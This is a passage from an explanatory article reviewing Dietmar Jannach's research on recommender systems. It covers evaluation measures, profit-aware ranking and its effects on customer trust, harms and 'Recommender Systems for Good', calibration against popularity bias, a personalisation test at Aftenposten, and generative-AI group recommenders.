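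| Sales and revenue | A shop for mobile games: 3.6 per cent more sales than without recommendations | A short test misses later effects |
| Sales distribution, meaning which items people buy | An online retailer: niche items sold better, but popular ones gained even more | A shift need not bring in more money |
| Engagement | swissinfo.ch: visits 2.5 times as long as without recommendations | Its link to customer loyalty is often an assumption |

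Jannach and a colleague had run the test with mobile games in 2009. Neither the number of people who looked at a game nor the number who downloaded one reliably predicted sales. Some algorithms mainly led people to free demos.

Sales are the most informative of these measures, but the reported gains vary widely, from about 1 per cent to over 500 per cent according to Jannach and Bauer. In the review itself, most gains are between 1 and 5 per cent, and the largest is "almost 500 %", from a one-week test on part of eBay's site in 2011. Five years later, another eBay team reported a 6 per cent rise in revenue for a similar kind of recommendation. The later team had improved on a hand-tuned model, while a gain of 500 per cent is probably only possible if the old system hardly works.

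As in offline experiments, the size of a gain depends on the baseline. Suppose a shop sells goods for 100 euros a day without recommendations, 120 with a list of bestsellers and 126 with a new algorithm. Its owner can truthfully report a gain of 26 per cent over no recommendations or 5 per cent over the bestseller list. Published reports often say little about the baseline and almost never say whether the result is statistically significant. A company may need millions of users to detect a change of 0.5 per cent.

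Jannach and Jugovac are themselves sometimes too trusting of evidence. They write that Mortimer, the cigar adviser, significantly changed what customers bought, although the original study had no comparison group.

The review also suggests that researchers may be working on the wrong part of the system. At swissinfo.ch, a better algorithm increased clicks in longer visits by about 35 per cent. When the team then changed the size and position of the recommendations on the page, clicks doubled.

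In the handbook chapter, Jannach and Zanker sorted the measures by four sources of value in online business. Efficiency means that people find things with less effort, and complementarities come from selling goods that go together. Lock-in keeps customers from leaving, and novelty covers new kinds of business, such as nudging people towards healthier food. They concede that no measure captures any of these exactly.

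Even a purchase doesn't prove that a recommendation was good. In experiments by Adomavicius and colleagues, people were willing to pay more for songs when the predicted ratings they saw were random or artificially raised. The recommendations influenced them whether or not the songs suited their taste.

### Interest times profit

A company can use value to choose what to recommend, as well as measuring it afterwards. This is called value-aware recommendation, and its best-known form takes account of profit. Suppose a shop has room to recommend one of two items. A customer has a 10 per cent chance of buying item A, which earns the shop 2 euros, and a 6 per cent chance of buying item B, which earns it 5 euros. An ordinary recommender shows her A. The expected profit is 0.10 × 2 = 0.20 euros for A and 0.06 × 5 = 0.30 euros for B, so a profit-aware recommender shows her B. *Economic Recommender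 Systems* (De Biasio, Navarin and Jannach, 2023) reviews 135 papers on this and related methods, and lists ranking by the customer's interest multiplied by profit among the earliest.

The formula leaves out what she would have bought without any recommendation. Suppose 1 per cent of customers would buy A unprompted and 5 per cent would buy B. Per 100 customers, recommending A then adds nine sales worth 18 euros, while recommending B adds one sale worth 5 euros, so the ranking reverses again.

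More seriously, the formula leaves out trust, because it treats each recommendation as if it had no effect on the next visit. Suppose the customer comes back 20 times if the shop shows her items like A, so the shop earns 20 × 0.20 = 4 euros. If it shows her items like B, she starts to feel that it is pushing whatever suits the shop and leaves after 12 visits, so the shop earns 12 × 0.30 = 3.60 euros.

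One remedy is to recommend profitable items only if the predicted interest is high enough. A minimum of 8 per cent would exclude item B. In *Price and Profit Awareness in Recommender Systems*, Jannach and Adomavicius (2017) used a simulation to study where to set this minimum. They took a million film ratings and gave each film a random profit between 0 and 4 dollars, with an average of 2. An algorithm predicted each user's ratings, and they recommended to each user the ten most profitable films with a predicted rating above a minimum.

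They first assumed that every user buys one film from the list. With a minimum rating of about 4.5, the average profit rose from about 2 to 3 dollars with hardly any loss of accuracy. With a minimum of 4, it rose by more than 80 per cent, and accuracy fell by less than 10 per cent. They then assumed, more realistically, that people are much less likely to buy films with lower predicted ratings. Under this assumption, profit was highest with a minimum of 4.5 and fell when they lowered the minimum further. Ranking by predicted rating alone earned 1.30 dollars per user, less than any profit-aware setting they show.

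Jannach and Adomavicius call these results "strong indicators" of the economic potential, which seems overstated. Because the profits were random, most users probably had some films they would like that also earned a lot. In a real shop, popular items sometimes have lower margins, which makes the choice between interest and profit harder. The simulated users also never lost trust in the shop.

Umberto Panniello and colleagues emailed recommendations to 260 real customers for nine weeks. Recommendations that balanced profit and relevance brought in almost twice the revenue of purely content-based ones, and trust did not immediately fall. But the researchers could not see what participants bought offline, so they counted some highly rated items as purchases. *Beyond Personalization* (2019) cites this study and one other, and both found higher revenue without a significant loss of satisfaction.

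In a two-week A/B test with a million users of an Alibaba app store, a profit-aware algorithm raised profit by 32 per cent while the conversion rate fell by 6 per cent. As with item B, fewer people bought but the company earned more. Two weeks is too short to find out whether the people who did not buy come back.

Jannach and his co-authors acknowledge that profit-aware ranking may therefore work against the consumer. In 2016 he and Adomavicius described shoppers who think they are seeing the most relevant items and keep making poor purchases. De Biasio and colleagues write that methods designed for the company's benefit may not recommend what is best for users. They argue that a company has to balance the two interests because disappointed customers leave. Kartik Hosanagar and colleagues had turned this idea into a rule in 2008, under which the system favours profitable items while customers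 trust it and returns to the most relevant ones when trust runs low.

This protects the customer only if she notices what is happening and can easily go elsewhere. Lock-in makes it harder for her to leave, and the handbook chapter counts it as a source of value. A shop that follows Hosanagar's rule can also erode her trust until doing so starts to cost the shop money.

However, taking money into account can help both businesses and customers. Jannach and Ludewig found that a fashion retailer's recommendations led to purchases more than twice as often when they matched the price level of the items a customer was already looking at.

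### Has research practice changed?

In 2016, Jannach and Adomavicius examined 63 long papers from two years of RecSys. About 85 per cent used at least one accuracy measure, and about 20 per cent looked at clicks or similar measures. The 2020 survey instead counted the share of papers that used only offline experiments, so the two surveys can't show a trend.

In their 2023 review, De Biasio and colleagues found that even researchers who study the economic side of recommender systems use offline evaluations more often than tests with people. The review lists only 13 studies with an A/B test or a user study. All 13 reported gains, which suggests that failures go unpublished, and most of the tests lasted less than three weeks. Only 15 of the 135 papers reviewed came with code.

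Only one of the 21 datasets that researchers in this area use most contains profit figures. Companies keep these figures secret, so several research teams made them up, as Jannach and Adomavicius had done. The complaint that academics lack access to real systems is therefore stronger here than Jannach and Bauer allow in their reply. Outside researchers can learn from a user study whether people like a recommendation, but not what the shop earned from it.

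Neither this review nor the 2025 paper by Said, Pera and Ekstrand suggests that the "paradigm shift" Jannach and Bauer called for has happened.

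## What has he said about harms, social benefit and generative AI?

Jannach thinks researchers pay too little attention both to the harm recommender systems can do and to the good they could do for society. He also writes about generative AI, and is more hopeful about it than readers of his criticism might expect.

### Harms that few researchers measure

In *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy*, their criticism of the field's reliance on easy measures, Jannach and Bauer also listed what can go wrong:

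| Who is at risk | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Consumers | Poor decisions that cost them time or money, lists that make choosing harder, a one-sided picture of products or opinions, loss of privacy |
| The organisation that runs the system | Missed sales, customers who stop trusting the recommendations or the company itself, loss of public trust |
| Society | Filter bubbles and echo chambers, where people mostly see what they already believe, and discrimination |

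One of these harms can lead to another. A system that learns from skewed data may treat a minority unfairly. Customers who notice may stop trusting the company, and so may the public once the problem becomes widely known.

Jannach and Bauer complain that most measures capture only positive effects. For example, an accuracy measure counts the recommendations a user liked but not the purchases she regretted. Their own list of harms doesn't fill this gap because it has no estimates of how often they occur.

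### Recommender Systems for Good

In *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)*, a 2024 opinion paper that appeared in TORS in 2025, Jannach, Said, Marko Tkalčič and Zanker distinguish between avoiding harm and doing good. They give the example of a social network whose algorithm learns that hateful posts attract many comments. If the company then shows fewer such posts, it is limiting a harm that its own business goals caused. Another network might set out from the start to balance political viewpoints, and might even attract customers that way. They count only the second network's system as a recommender system "for good".

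They judge a system by its purpose, not its subject, so a shop that favours sustainable products can qualify. They admit that the two aims overlap. The aims may also be hard to tell apart from outside, since both networks could show their users much the same posts.

They think research neglects such purposes because testing another algorithm on film ratings is easier. They checked all 65 papers on recommender systems at the SIGIR conferences from 2022 to 2024 and found no user studies or interdisciplinary work. SIGIR is one of the conferences where they see the strongest focus on algorithms, so the count doesn't represent the whole field. They suspect that much of the research on offline accuracy may be "almost entirely worthless in practice".

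Their survey of existing work covers five areas:

| Area | What a system might recommend | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Diets, exercises, doctors, messages for people giving up smoking | Bad advice can hurt a patient |
| Education | Courses and learning materials | Easy courses bring good marks but may teach little |
| Personal development, wellbeing and safety | Training plans for marathon runners, privacy settings for photos | Users' clicks may not reveal their goals |
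| Society and politics | Posts that people with differing views endorse, schools for poorer families | Showing more varied content can sometimes increase polarisation |
| Environment | Ways to save energy, greener transport, less crowded places | Most systems for farmers are not personalised |

Education shows why accuracy is a poor guide here. A system can recommend material that a student will probably master, or material that covers what she doesn't yet understand. Both approaches use the same prediction of how well she will do but lead to opposite recommendations. Finding out which works better requires checking what she has learned months later.

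Jannach and three colleagues therefore ask researchers to work with experts in the relevant field, test their systems with people, and follow the effects for long enough. They also want researchers to ask users about their goals instead of only interpreting their behavior. This is slow work in a field where researchers publish quickly. Reviewers used to datasets with thousands of users may also reject a user study as too small. Jannach and his colleagues support AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's proposal that journals review papers first and conferences then choose from the accepted ones. They also suggest that conferences give awards for benefits to society.

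Several of the systems the paper presents as examples were meant to do good but had hardly been tested on people. The marathon work relied largely on offline experiments, and no real users had tried a system that uses wearable sensors to recommend ways to become happier. The paper also leaves open who decides what is good. Asking users works for personal goals, but a driver may not share a city's goal of getting her to take the bus.

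### Popular items and unfamiliar ones

Popularity bias is the tendency to recommend what is already popular. Jannach has studied it with Christoph Trattner and others in MediaFutures, the Norwegian research centre connected with his Bergen chair. The University of Klagenfurt's *Publications* page lists a 2022 paper on the "potential and limits" of calibration, which is one remedy, and a 2023 field study of calibration.

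Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, reviewed 53 papers on this remedy. If a user has watched 70 romances and 30 action films, a calibrated list contains about 70 per cent romances and 30 per cent action films. A list can also be calibrated to match how popular the user's past choices were. An ordinary algorithm first predicts how relevant each item is, and a second program then reorders the list to bring it closer to the user's past choices.

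Suppose that half the films a user has watched were popular ones, so the target for a recommendation list is 50 per cent popular films. List A has an average predicted relevance of 0.80, but 90 per cent of its films are popular, which leaves a gap of 0.40 from the target. List B has a relevance of 0.74 and meets the target exactly. The program scores each list as (1 − λ) × relevance − λ × gap, where λ is the weight given to calibration. With λ = 0.1, A scores 0.68 and B about 0.67, so the user sees A. With λ = 0.5, A scores 0.20 and B 0.37, so the user sees B.

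Someone has to choose this weight and set the threshold for "popular". Corrêa da Silva and Jannach point out that old preferences may no longer matter, and that calibration can reduce variety for a user whose past choices were all similar. Calibration can therefore correct a biased algorithm, but it can also keep a user in a filter bubble.

*Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) reports that, on two film datasets and one of beer ratings, a standard recommender mostly suggested items too obscure for users' tastes. Recommending less popular items to everyone would make that mismatch worse.

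A company can also nudge people, which means presenting the options so that one choice becomes more likely without ruling out the others. Mathias Jesse and Jannach argued in *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* (2020) that ordinary recommenders already do this, because they put some items first, hide others and show what most people chose. In 2023 Jannach and four colleagues, led by Gabrielle Alves, published a study on nudging users towards items outside their usual tastes, with the warning "here be dragons" in its title.

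### A test at a Norwegian newspaper

MediaFutures also helped to fund an A/B test at Aftenposten, Norway's leading national newspaper. In *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2025) studied whether a newspaper can personalise its front page without giving up its editorial values. Jannach is one of the six authors, and three others work for Schibsted, which owns Aftenposten.

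Aftenposten's editors choose the first four articles and three or four further down by hand, and an algorithm places most of the rest. Until the experiment, it ranked them the same way for everyone, basing half of an article's score on popularity and half on recency and earlier click-through rate. In the new version, these factors made up 80 per cent of the score, and the individual reader's predicted interest made up the other 20 per cent. About 58,000 subscribers took part on their phones for 34 days from 30 November 2023.

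| Measure | Old version | Personalised version |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed articles that readers clicked on | 52.4% | 60.1% |
| Articles displayed per reader | 22.5 | 19.8 |
| Clicks per reader | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Average time on an article after a click | 103 seconds | 105 seconds |
| Clicks on popular articles, average per reader | 87.6% | 84.0% |
| Different articles displayed to the whole group per day | 142 | 245 |

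The click-through rate rose by almost 15 per cent, almost entirely because readers scrolled less. They clicked only about 1 per cent more often. This was still useful because they found something to read sooner. There was no sign of clickbait, as the share of articles that readers left almost at once stayed at 1.5 per cent.

Even the small rise in clicks may not be a gain for the newspaper, because the analysis left out the articles that editors had placed, and those may have lost clicks. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment at Google News in which better recommendations attracted 30 per cent more clicks. Clicks on the site as a whole did not rise, so the recommendations had apparently drawn readers away from other articles.

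The evidence on popularity bias is also weaker than it looks. The researchers report that the average popularity of displayed articles, measured daily, fell by 49 per cent. But they calculated this average by dividing the total number of article displays by the number of different articles, so it falls automatically when readers scroll less and the system spreads its recommendations over more articles. The share of clicks on popular articles is a better guide, and it fell by less than four percentage points. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes another news study in which anonymous readers also became less focused on popular articles after two weeks of personalised recommendations.

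Holzleitner and colleagues also found that displays and clicks were spread more evenly over the newspaper's sections, and they expect readers to be better informed in the long term. However, they measured this spread for each group as a whole, so the test doesn't show whether individual readers saw a wider range of subjects. If ten readers each saw only their favourite section, and each had a different favourite, the group's reading would still look perfectly varied. The test also didn't measure whether readers kept their subscriptions, but Aftenposten adopted the new version.

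### Generative AI

Before ChatGPT, Jannach had doubts about recommenders that learn from recorded dialogues how to hold a conversation. He and Ahtsham Manzoor subtitled their 2020 paper on these systems "A Long Way to Go?" In 2024 they and two colleagues published a user study of ChatGPT as a conversational recommender. The study is now mostly of historical interest because ChatGPT has changed so much, but by 2025 Jannach had cited it as part of "ample evidence" that language models can make recommendations in conversation with a single user.

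He also co-wrote a 2025 survey of recommenders built on foundation models, which are large models that can be adapted to many tasks. Its title names three approaches, which *Multi-Agent Video Recommenders* (2026) also distinguishes. In the feature-based approach, the model turns descriptions of users and items into numbers that an ordinary recommender can use. In the generative approach, the model writes the recommendations itself. In the agentic approach, it plans, remembers earlier conversations and talks with the user in ordinary language.

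Jannach's most detailed proposal is about recommendations for groups. In *Rethinking Group Recommender Systems in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), he, Amra Delić, Francesco Ricci and Zanker ask why so few group recommenders are in use after more than 25 years of research. Most of this research is about how best to combine individual preferences. If three friends would rate one film 5, 5 and 1 and another 4, 3 and 3, a simple system that averages the ratings would recommend the first (3.67 against 3.33), although one friend would hate it. Real friends would discuss the choice, and some might change their minds.

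The four therefore want to put an AI agent into the group's usual chat. It could summarise the discussion, ask quieter members what they think, suggest a compromise and book the table. Delić and Ricci had doubted in 2023 that generative AI could follow a group's progress towards a decision, but the new essay is more optimistic. Some evidence supports parts of the idea. In earlier experiments by Soomin Kim and colleagues, a chatbot that encouraged quiet members to speak led to a wider range of opinions. Nobody has yet tested the complete system, and most experiments with such chatbots have been short and run in laboratories.

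Jannach and colleagues warn that language models invent facts, give different answers to the same question and can be slow and expensive. Based partly on a 2024 survey, they also doubt that these models can make reliable plans with many steps, but AI agents have improved greatly since then. Their concerns about groups will probably last longer. An agent has to work out who is answering whom, and when to stay silent. It could also infer people's feelings, friendships and conflicts from a private chat. Jannach and Bauer listed privacy as a risk in 2020, but the essay's discussion of challenges covers technology, group psychology and evaluation, not privacy.

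In *Recommender Systems for Good*, he and his co-authors criticise the "immense carbon footprint" of large language models. They also expect these models to help make ranking a ready-made commodity, freeing researchers to work on problems that matter more to society. Ready-made ranking would remove one reason to keep inventing algorithms, but it wouldn't make user studies easier. He takes no position in these papers on catastrophic risks from AI or government regulation of it.

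Work from 2026 takes up the agents but also shows new dangers. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a roadmap for recommenders that act as agents, cites the foundation-model survey and research on using language-model agents to manipulate recommender systems. *AgentGR* (2026) uses such agents to simulate how a group reaches a decision, which it describes as a largely unexplored problem. Jannach and his co-authors welcome such simulations but warn that simulated people may behave unrealistically. They would ask real people to find out whether a group is satisfied with its choice and thinks the process was fair.
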